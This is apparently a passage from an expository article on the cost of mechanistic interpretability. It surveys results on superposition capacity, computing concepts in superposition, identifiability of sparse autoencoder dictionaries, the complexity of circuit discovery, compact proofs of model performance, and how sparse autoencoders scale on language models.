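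Including the constants makes a big difference. With ten active concepts out of a million and a tolerance of 0.5, enough to tell "on" from "off", Garg and colleagues' construction needs a width of about 22,000 to cover every input. Vompa's formula, with a 1% chance of failure, gives about 1,500. In a layer 4,096 wide, the construction covers only about a dozen concepts, far fewer than the 4,096 that a local code would hold. Vompa's formula allows nearly 10²⁰ concepts in the same layer if ten are active, but only about 44,000 if 32 are active. Garg and colleagues don't give the constant in their lower bound, so it is unclear how many more than a dozen concepts a better code could cover.

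*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact constants for a harder task, which is to read the AND of every pair of on-off concepts (whether both are active) when the concepts are stored in random directions. For k = 10 and a million concepts, the formulas give widths between about 1,370 and 2,580 for reading all 500 billion ANDs. For a billion concepts, the widths are between about 1,660 and 3,680. The lower figure in each range assumes a tuned threshold and requires only that all readings are probably correct. The higher figure assumes a simple midpoint threshold and requires the expected number of errors to approach zero, which is stricter because one rare input can produce many errors at once. The formulas describe the limit of large k and N, so they are only a rough guide at k = 10.

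The directions in trained networks differ from random ones. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from inside a language model. The minimum interference each matrix allowed was 0.6% to 20% above the general minimum, while random directions came within 0.05% of it. As more concepts became active, some concept eventually became unreadable by any linear probe. This happened in every released matrix with 4 to 40 fewer active concepts than in a random code of the same shape. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess interference seems to come from what the model had learned. These failure points are worst cases and don't measure how often a reading goes wrong in ordinary use.

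In Vompa's example, "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which helps a reader when they occur together but causes trouble with "Christmas in July". Something like the typical-input bound is probably enough for reading ordinary text, but anyone checking how a model behaves in unusual situations should worry about the worst case.

Non-linear decoding can also recover concepts that a linear probe reads badly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a neuron outputs the value of one on-off concept minus the value of another. If each concept is independently active 1% of the time, the best linear probe explains only half the variance of each. A decoder that reads positive outputs as the first concept and negative outputs as the second explains 99%. It fails only when both concepts are active, because the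 neuron then outputs zero, as it does when neither is active. A poor linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

Better decoding takes more computation. When Vompa replaced activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.100. An autoencoder that found the active features one at a time, over 32 rounds, cut the rise to 0.041 but used roughly 16 times as much computation. Another iterative method used the same amount of computation but did slightly worse than the ordinary autoencoder.

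### Computing new concepts

Storing concepts takes fewer neurons than computing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that a network needs at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons and N log N parameters to compute N new concepts, where each is the AND of two existing ones, such as "is a London borough" and "is south of the Thames".

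The proof works by counting the possible tasks. In the simplest version, the network must output N on-off inputs in a given new order, and there are N! possible orders. If one network design can produce any of them, each order needs its own setting of the parameters, so the parameters must hold about log₂(N!) bits. That is 18.5 bits per concept for a million concepts and 28.5 for a billion. The count for ANDs works the same way, because the network must be able to compute any list of N pairs. Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that make mistakes on a fixed share of the inputs, as long as that share is below half.

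The bound on bits gives a bound on neurons if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of n × n weight matrices. To compute N concepts, n² must then be at least of the order of N log N, so n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) concepts. For 4,096 neurons, n²/ln n is about 2 million. By contrast, the number of concepts that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width.

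Adler and Shavit also show how to build such a network with O(√N log N) neurons, which is close to the minimum. In the basic version, they assign each AND a random set of neurons. The network routes both inputs of the AND to that set, and each active input adds 1 to every neuron in it. Each neuron also has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both inputs are active and 0 if only one is. The sets for different ANDs overlap, which causes stray activity. The network averages over each set to dilute this activity and uses a threshold to remove the rest.

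This version suits inputs that each appear in up to N^¼ of the ANDs, or about 32 when N is a million. Adler and Shavit use other methods for inputs that appear in more. They prove the result for at most two active inputs. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the cost by a factor of order k2ᵏ log N, and k2ᵏ alone is 10,240 when k = 10.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that seems at first to beat the lower bound. It computes the AND of every pair of M inputs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active, and a reader finds the AND of a pair by averaging the neurons that receive both inputs. The paper proves that, for a fixed k, about √M neurons are enough even when the inputs are in superposition, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number of pairs,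 N, is about M²/2, so this is roughly N^¼ neurons, far below √(N log N).

The results don't conflict, because Hänni and colleagues' network always computes the same complete list of ANDs, while Adler and Shavit's must be able to compute any list someone chooses. Similarly, a short program can print the squares of the first million numbers, but a phone book with a million arbitrary numbers needs a million entries. Much of the information a language model stores about the world is probably more like the phone book, since no short rule gives the political control of every London council. If so, Adler and Shavit's bound is the better guide to how many parameters a model needs to store it.

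Asymptotic results can also look better than they are at practical sizes. When the inputs are not in superposition, the construction by Hänni and colleagues needs a number of neurons proportional to only log⁸ M, but Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ of a million is about 25 billion. In deep circuits, small errors in one layer's output grow in the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert a correcting layer after each computing layer, and the required width rises to about k² times the two-thirds power of the circuit's width.

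They also proved that a suitable linear probe can read any pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Such a layer has learned nothing, and later layers need not use any of those ANDs. It may therefore be possible to read many more concepts from a network than the network uses.

Small trained networks do use some of these methods. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks to compute ANDs and found in them the shared sets of neurons from Adler and Shavit's construction. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with 50 neurons and 100 input features, trained to set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. According to Shi and colleagues, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest when trained with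 the usual squared error. When training penalised the fourth power of the error instead, the network handled all 100, though its outputs were somewhat weakened. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

Someone studying this network neuron by neuron would have to disentangle 10 to 12 features in each one. But once the researchers had the list of which neurons each feature used, they needed only three more numbers to reproduce most of the network's performance. The general scheme has to be learned only once, and each further feature adds one entry to the list.

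### The cost of one reading

Once a linear probe for a concept has been found, reading that concept takes d multiplications and about as many additions. If the layer is just wide enough to keep Garg and colleagues' guarantee for every input, with ten active concepts and a tolerance of 0.5, a reading takes about 22,000 multiplications when the layer holds a million concepts and 33,000 when it holds a billion. Both are trivial for a computer, and a person who looks only at the result spends the same time on each.

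In a local code, reading a concept means looking at one neuron, but the layer needs N neurons to hold N concepts. A shared layer read with linear probes needs far fewer neurons and only a little more computation per reading. With a billion concepts, the local code saves 33,000 multiplications per reading but needs about 30,000 times as many neurons.

This weakens the argument that the work grows linearly with N, at least for reading, because in a wide enough layer one bound covers all N − 1 pairs. But the guarantee eventually fails if N or k grows while the width stays fixed. It also applies only to linear probes. A reader who uses the non-linear decoder of compressed sensing needs all N directions for every reading, so the computation for even one concept grows with N.

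For computed concepts, the minimum number of parameters per concept grows roughly as log N. Someone accounting for every parameter would have about 50% more to explain per concept in a system with a billion concepts than in one with a million. That is much smaller than the thousandfold increase in the argument that work per concept grows linearly with N, though parameters, like circuit size, are only a rough guide to hours of work.

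The theorems assume the probe is already known, so they don't count the work of finding it, including any data needed to learn the features. They also don't count how hard the concept is to understand. In the same layer, a probe for "is a London borough" needs exactly as many multiplications as a probe for a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed.

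## The cost of finding an unknown concept and proving an explanation

Nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. Someone looking for unknown concepts has to work out from the network's activations alone which directions the network uses and which features are active on each input. That takes data and computation. The result is only a hypothesis about the network, and proving it takes more computation.

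### When there is only one dictionary to find

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write the problem as a product of two tables, X = HV. Each row of X holds the activations for one token, each row of V holds the direction of one feature, and H records how strongly each feature is active on each token. The researcher sees only X, and there are usually many ways to split it into H and V, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that each token has only a few active features and that no feature has a negative strength. They prove that if the data have this structure and meet some further conditions, one way of training a sparse autoencoder recovers every feature. Their method repeatedly adjusts each unit's threshold so that the unit is active on a suitable share of the inputs. They believe it is the first training method for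 sparse autoencoders with such a guarantee. It is hard to check whether the guarantee applies to a real language model, because nobody has a list of the model's true features.

Even a researcher who knows the dictionary may not be able to tell which features are active. Suppose a dictionary has three directions: right (1, 0), up (0, 1) and diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) can be written as 2 of "right" plus 1 of "up", or as 1 of "right" plus about 1.41 of "diagonal". Both decompositions are exact and use two features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations just as accurately but picks different features on some inputs.

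Nelson and colleagues also prove that two training runs arrive at nearly the same dictionary and the same active features if both rebuild the activations accurately, the features appear in enough different combinations and strengths, and the features active on any two inputs have directions nearly at right angles. Checking the angles for every possible combination is infeasible because there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 active features from 4,096, so the theorem requires the condition only for combinations that occur. It also assumes unlimited data. On artificial data with random directions, their best autoencoder picked almost the same features in every run, but on a language model's activations, its choices matched across runs slightly less often than a standard autoencoder's.

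Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that under certain conditions no completely different list of concepts describes the activations equally well. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a list of M, that the directions are distinct enough for the features to be read back, and that the inputs cover every combination of K features in enough variety. Then any exact list with fewer than M entries must use at least 2K features on some input. For example, if the true list has a million entries and up to ten are active at a time, an exact list of 999,999 must use at least 20 on some input.

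Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person wants to describe a tree on its own, which takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The theorem allows longer dictionaries that are just as exact, so a researcher who makes the dictionary too large loses the guarantee.

Real dictionaries are usually too short to hold every feature, and they rebuild the activations only approximately. For these dictionaries, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. If a dictionary has room for m features, the principle uses the total frequency of all features except the m most often active. A well-trained dictionary recovers any feature whose own frequency is larger than this total by some constant factor. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features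 and add rarer ones. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained.

The principle also requires that each feature sometimes appears without each of the others. "Is a London borough" doesn't meet this requirement, because it never appears without "is a local authority". The direction of the narrower concept is then no longer unique, because it can absorb part of the broader one. Peng and colleagues show that, for families of one broad concept and two narrower ones, a dictionary can still recover when each concept is active, which is enough for someone who labels features by looking at the texts that activate them.

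If a layer consisted of separate blocks, each with its own features, a researcher could learn a small dictionary for each block, and only combinations of features within a block would matter. This should make the conditions easier to meet, but none of the three papers proves it. The researcher would also have to find the blocks first.

### How much data a rare concept takes

The recovery principle doesn't say how much text a researcher needs. Zipf's law gives a rough idea. It is a rule of thumb for word frequencies, according to which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. Suppose concepts follow the same rule. The concept in place r then makes up 1/(rS) of all concept occurrences, where S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about ln N + 0.58. The rarest concept makes up 1/(NS) of them. To see it 100 times on average,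 a researcher has to go through

100 · N · (ln N + 0.58)

concept occurrences. The figure of 100 sightings is arbitrary, but any other number would change the total in proportion. The table also shows a steeper law, in which the concept in place r appears 1/r² as often as the most common one.

| N | Zipf's law: total | Per concept | Steeper law: total | Per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750,000 | 750 | 164 million | 164,000 |
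| 1,000,000 | 1.4 billion | 1,440 | 164 trillion | 164 million |

An input with ten active concepts counts as ten occurrences, so 1.4 billion occurrences correspond to about 140 million tokens.

Under Zipf's law, the data per concept roughly doubles when N grows a thousandfold. The increase is small because all concepts share the same text. By the time the rarest of a million concepts has appeared 100 times, the most common has appeared 100 million times, and half of all concepts have appeared between 100 and 200 times. Under the steeper law, the data per concept grows in proportion to N, as in the argument for linear cost, but not because of interference.

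The steeper law is better for the recovery principle because the features that don't fit into the dictionary add up to less. The number of features that the principle guarantees will be recovered then grows as the square root of the dictionary's size, so quadrupling the dictionary doubles that number. Under Zipf's law itself, the principle guarantees almost nothing. Even if the unknown constant factor were 1, a dictionary with room for half of all features would be guaranteed to recover only the most common one. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger fraction in simulations and don't think their bound is tight.

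Any system that learned its concepts from data has this cost, whether or not it is modular. Giving a rare concept its own module doesn't make the concept appear more often, but choosing the right text does. Someone interested in local government can read council minutes, where London boroughs are far more common than in ordinary text. This works equally well for a network without modules, though, and it requires knowing roughly what to look for. The cost disappears if people write the modules by hand. A Wikidata editor who adds a village in Peru needs a source for it, regardless of how often people mention the village.

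### The length of an explanation

Once a dictionary exists, an explanation has to refer to its entries. Naming one of a million features takes about 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to single it out. Naming one of 34 million takes about 25 bits, so making the dictionary 34 times as large makes each name only about a quarter longer.

Description length extends this counting to a whole explanation. It is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation plus the number needed to correct it wherever it differs from the network. A short but wrong explanation still has a long total description, because its corrections are long. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to explanations made of parts. It divides the description length of a network between the parts and the wiring that connects them, and adds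 a separate term for relating each part to human ideas.

In the worked example, a small classifier takes 64 input features and scores two animals and two colours. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram counts as 16.

| Description | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table from all inputs to all outputs | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour parts that share an intermediate result | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
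| The same, with the colour part cut off from the shared result | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last description is the modular one, because the animal and colour parts no longer have anything in common. Most of the saving comes earlier, from introducing the intermediate result, which saves 272 bits. Separating the two parts saves another 80. Gauderis and colleagues call the encoding naive and care more about the direction of the change than the exact numbers.

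Modules save many more bits per output in larger systems. Under the same assumptions, a table from 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs takes about 8,000 bits per output. If it splits into 100 modules with ten inputs and ten outputs each, it takes about 85. With 100,000 inputs and outputs, the single table takes 800,000 bits per output, while modules of the same size still need about 85, plus a bit or two to identify the right module. Measured in bits, the arguments for constant and linear cost therefore both hold, provided that the modular system does split this way.

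Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem by Danhofer and others (2025) as a reason to expect that networks can be split. According to the theorem, any function that a computer can compute efficiently breaks down into parts that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial. This supports their expectation less than it seems to, because the parts don't have to match anything a person has a word for. Shah didn't think he understood his laptop, even though its processor also breaks down into simple gates with a few inputs each.

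Shorter descriptions can therefore be harder to understand. According to Gauderis and colleagues, a shorter description gives a better explanation only if it saves more bits than the extra bits needed to relate its parts to human ideas. They don't measure those extra bits. They show that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret, but designing such a code requires first knowing what people find easy.

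The hope that compression leads to understanding rests on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form essential for interpretability research, but they offer no arguments that it is true and leave open which kinds of intelligence are suitable. They also point out that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't generally make it easier to understand.

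The opposite possibility is what they call an alien concept, which is important to the network's computation but which nobody can translate into human terms. Such a concept would be impossible to label at any N. Modularity wouldn't help, since a module can contain an alien concept and still have clear connections to everything else.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

Tracing a concept often means looking for its circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard this search is in networks of fully connected layers, which are also part of the transformers behind most language models. One problem they analyze is finding a set of at most u neurons that produces the network's output for a given input when all other neurons are switched off. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets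 of ten.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. For such problems, the running time of every known algorithm grows faster than any polynomial in the worst case. If the circuit has to reproduce the network's output for every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why some circuits look right on a test set but fail on other inputs.

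Finding the smallest circuit is hard even when the circuit is small and the network is shallow. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can confine the steep growth in running time to the size of the circuit, the depth of the network, the number of inputs and outputs or the largest weight, even if all of these stay small. The problem also remains hard if we accept a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest.

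Some easier questions can be answered efficiently. One is whether any neuron responds strongly to every example of a concept and weakly to every counterexample. A computer only has to check each neuron against each example, so 4,096 neurons and 200 examples take about 800,000 comparisons. This search works for a local code. In a distributed representation it is just as fast, but it may find no such neuron.

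Another efficient search finds a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without. A simple method is to switch off neurons one by one until the output changes. The circuit that was left just before the change needs the last neuron switched off. The rest of that circuit may include many useless neurons, which a person tracing the concept also has to read. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time when the effect is small, mostly finds circuits of this kind.

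Known modules could make an exhaustive search feasible. Suppose 1,000 neurons fall into 50 modules of 20, and a researcher can judge each module's contribution separately. Trying every subset within every module would take about 52 million trials, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for every subset of the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues prove a similar result for the narrower question of whether a behaviour on one input survives the removal of any few neurons from a chosen group. The running time grows steeply only with the size of the group, so a module of 20 neurons is manageable even in a large network. However, they didn't test modularity, so their results don't show how much it would help with finding a circuit.

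All of these hardness results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. The results also don't establish how the cost grows with N. The search can already be hard for a single behaviour.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The strictest way to check an explanation is to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The researchers then wrote computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

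Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding. Shorter proofs have to use some knowledge of how the network works. These networks give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number they attend to most. A proof based on such an account has to assume the worst case for anything the account leaves out.

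| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees | Growth with the number of possible values, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | v⁵ |
| Split the network into three paths and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | v³ |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% | v² |

The second proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, because if these networks get certain simpler inputs right, they also get the more complicated ones right. The third proof avoids even those checks by treating small numbers as a group and bounding several parts of the network separately.

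Proofs of similar length can give different guarantees. The third proof includes a refinement that keeps it from combining a worst case for one part of the network with an incompatible worst case for another. Without that refinement, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks that fitted their explanation more closely. Researchers can therefore use proofs to grade explanations, since a proof based on a poor explanation has to be either long or weak.

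If each of the v numbers counts as a concept, the proofs also show how the work per concept grows. Doubling v multiplies it by 16 for the first proof, by 4 for the second and by 2 for the third, so even in the shortest proof it grows linearly with v. This growth may be due more to the available methods than to the networks, because Gross and colleagues couldn't find a much shorter way to check the copying step, or a way to avoid multiplying out its full table, which has an entry for every pair of numbers.

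The biggest obstacle was noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced several of a network's tables with simpler versions, the combined error was small in practice. But a proof has to cover the case where all the small errors add up instead of cancelling, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude too large to be useful. The gap between reading concepts on typical inputs and reading them on every input is similar. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel, and they suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases.

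Modules would limit how far errors can combine. If two modules exchanged no information, a proof could treat them separately, and its length would be the sum of the lengths of the two separate proofs. Modules in trained networks usually exchange a little information, so a proof would have to bound every exchange, and many small exchanges could cause the same problem as any other noise. Gross and colleagues didn't compare more and less modular networks, so their results don't show whether modularity shortens proofs in practice.

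A follow-up, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), shows that proofs about neurons working together don't always have to be long. It studies networks that do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. ("Modular" in the title refers to this arithmetic, not to modules.) It finds that each neuron in one layer computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the layer adds up the rectangles to approximate the whole area. No single neuron holds the answer, but the same explanation covers every neuron in the layer. This explanation makes it possible to bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without checking every pair of inputs.

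## Extracting concepts from trained language models: coverage and cost

Researchers can't check whether a language model meets the conditions of these theorems, but they can train larger and larger dictionaries and see which concepts appear. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic has since replaced that model, but the study is still useful for seeing how coverage grows with dictionary size.

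### Three dictionaries for one model

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the activations halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and each autoencoder accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features in the larger autoencoders were dead, which the researchers defined as never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

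| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Live features | Features for "San Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the dead features may just be rare. If a concept appears at random, on average once in 12 million tokens, there is a 43% chance that a sample of 10 million tokens won't contain it.

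To look for a particular concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that responded most strongly to the last token. Claude described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32.

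A concept that lacks its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. Lewisham might similarly be represented by features for "local authority" and "south-east London", in which case a search for a Lewisham feature would find nothing.

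Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency per token was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. The threshold was similar across categories, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided after adjustment for the number of live features. The researchers concluded that a dictionary probably needs about a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

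Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features the model has and no way to tell when they had found them all. They thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short. Researchers can calculate coverage as a percentage only when they have a list to check against, such as the boroughs or the chemical elements. For everything else, they can plot what they found against the size of the dictionary but not against N. All three dictionaries also describe the same model, so N is the same in every row of the table. The rows show how the work grows as researchers look for more concepts in one model, not how it grows when a model has more concepts.

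### Splitting and absorption

One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary becomes two and then eleven in the larger ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The new features have directions similar to the old one but respond to more specific things. Larger dictionaries also contain features that don't come from a split. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart nearby in the smallest.

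Splitting makes it hard to say what the cost per concept is. The model's knowledge of San Francisco is the same in all three dictionaries, but someone who wants to suppress it must find one feature in the smallest and eleven in the largest. If each feature costs the same to understand, the cost per feature stays flat while the cost of understanding "San Francisco" rises elevenfold. But someone who wants to tell Alcatraz from the Presidio is better off with the largest dictionary, which has a feature for each.

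Absorption is harder to notice. Training penalizes an autoencoder for its active features, so it can reduce the penalty by using one feature where two would be more accurate. Suppose it has a feature for London boroughs in general and another for Lewisham. The Lewisham feature can also encode the fact that Lewisham is a borough, and the general feature can then activate for the other boroughs but not for Lewisham. A person who reads the texts that activate the general feature most strongly would label it "London borough" and miss the exception unless they tested the label on each borough. A dictionary with a larger number of specific features may contain more such exceptions, so the work of checking a general concept can grow with the size of the dictionary.

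The usual checks are better at catching features that respond to text outside their label than at catching absorption. For four features with simple meanings, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations each on how well the text fitted the label. Strong activations fitted very well and weak ones less so. The researchers found it much harder to measure whether a feature responds to all the text its label describes, which is the test that would reveal absorption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still lists splitting and absorption among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with dead, duplicated and unstable features.

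### The computation for one more feature

The computation needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues also reasoned that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Together, these make the computation proportional to the square of the number of features. Doubling the dictionary then quadruples the total computation and doubles the average per feature, and adding one more feature always takes about twice the average. If the share of dead features stayed the same, a dictionary with a billion live features would take about 7,000 times as much computation as the one with 12 million.

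This linear growth in compute per concept matches what the argument about interacting pairs predicts, but it has a different cause. Under these assumptions, the data per feature stays constant, but the work per token grows because every token has to pass through the whole dictionary. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a mixture of experts might greatly reduce the compute that large dictionaries need, since each token would pass through only a few parts. This would make the dictionary more modular without changing the model it describes.

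In their experiments, the growth was probably somewhat slower than the two rules imply. For a given amount of computation, they looked for the numbers of features and training steps that minimised the training loss, which combines the error in rebuilding the activations with the penalty for active features. As computation increased, both numbers grew roughly as power laws, and the number of features grew somewhat faster. Minimising this loss doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder sees the rarest concepts often enough to learn them.

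Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training the model, and that the field therefore needed far more efficient methods. Shah's estimate that understanding a network costs 50,000 times as much as training it covered only salaries. The computation would be an additional expense, incurred before anyone read the labels.

### When lower error doesn't mean more concepts

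With the best division of computation, the training loss also fell roughly as a power law. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that the loss can fall without the dictionary finding more concepts at a steady rate.

They start with a simple case in which each feature is either present or absent and needs only one dictionary entry. The *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α). An autoencoder with *n* entries minimizes its loss by covering the *n* most common features. The remaining loss is proportional to *n*^−α, so with α = 0.5, making the dictionary 100 times as large cuts the loss to a tenth. In this case, each added entry represents a new feature, and features enter the dictionary in order of frequency, much as Templeton and colleagues observed.

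Some features may instead form a continuous family, called a manifold. The time of day, for instance, might be a direction that can point anywhere around a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle and found that adding entries kept lowering the loss, with each entry active on a shorter arc. The loss levelled off after dozens of entries for the circle and after thousands for some other shapes.

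Now suppose that every feature is a family of this kind, and that the loss on each falls as its number of entries to the power −β. If β is larger than α, the number of families found still grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller, adding entries to the common families continues to reduce the loss enough to be worthwhile, and the number of families found grows only as *n*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, making the dictionary 100 times as large increases the number of families found by a factor of about 29. The total loss follows a power law in both cases, so a smooth loss curve doesn't show which case applies.

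A single common family can cause the problem. In one simulation, the most common feature was continuous and the others were either present or absent. A dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because the other 97 million entries all described the continuous one.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real language models, because nobody has measured α or β for one. When their artificial features varied in strength as well as direction, the autoencoders stopped adding entries early, and real features may well vary in both. The analysis also assumes that each entry belongs to only one feature, which absorption violates. Still, the analysis gives a reason to be careful with the eleven San Francisco features. Their number alone doesn't show whether they are distinctions that the model uses or arbitrary pieces of a continuous family.

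### Whether more data finds the same features

Researchers who have studied a feature in one dictionary want the next dictionary to contain it too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much training data this takes. They trained four types of autoencoder on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with autoencoders trained on 500 million. Each dictionary had either 16,384 or 65,536 entries.

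The autoencoders learned to reconstruct activations early in training. Ghosh and colleagues measured "loss recovered" for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. This score is 0% if using the reconstruction harms the model's predictions as much as setting the activations to zero, and 100% if it does no harm. After training on 5 million tokens, two types of autoencoder scored less than one percentage point below their scores at 500 million.

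These scores can make autoencoders look better than they are. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, 2024) that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model predicting text no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Such a large difference in computation can appear as a small rise in loss. Under the scaling law that Filan used, cutting the computation to a tenth raises the loss by only 12%.

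To see whether two dictionaries contained the same features, Ghosh and colleagues paired their entries one to one, first using the directions that detect a feature and then using the directions that rebuild the activations. They counted a strict match if both methods paired the same two entries and the entries' directions were within about 46 degrees of each other both times. Random directions in such wide layers are nearly at right angles, so a match this close is unlikely to arise by chance. The table gives the share of strict matches with the 500-million-token dictionary for two of the four types. Training penalizes ReLU autoencoders for active features, while BatchTopK autoencoders keep only the strongest features in each batch of tokens.

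| Model | Autoencoder | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Without the condition on angles, the matches look much better. For Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK, the two pairings agreed on 67% of the entries at 5 million tokens and 83% at 50 million. But two entries can be each other's best match and still mean different things. In one such pair, the entry from the dictionary trained on less data was labeled as medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other was labeled as mathematical expressions and code.

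Anyone who replaces a dictionary with a better one may therefore have to redo much of the labelling and checking for concepts already covered. More data reduces this extra work, but perhaps not to zero. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders learn substantially different features from the same data if they start from different random settings. The dictionary trained on 500 million tokens is thus only a reference point, since some of its features might not appear in a second run.

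More data didn't reliably improve the features themselves. For ReLU autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, absorption was about 10 percentage points higher on average with 500 million tokens than with 5 million. Automatic labels scored 2 to 3 points better with 500 million tokens than with 5 million, but scores differed little between 50 million and 500 million, and in some settings less data gave better labels.

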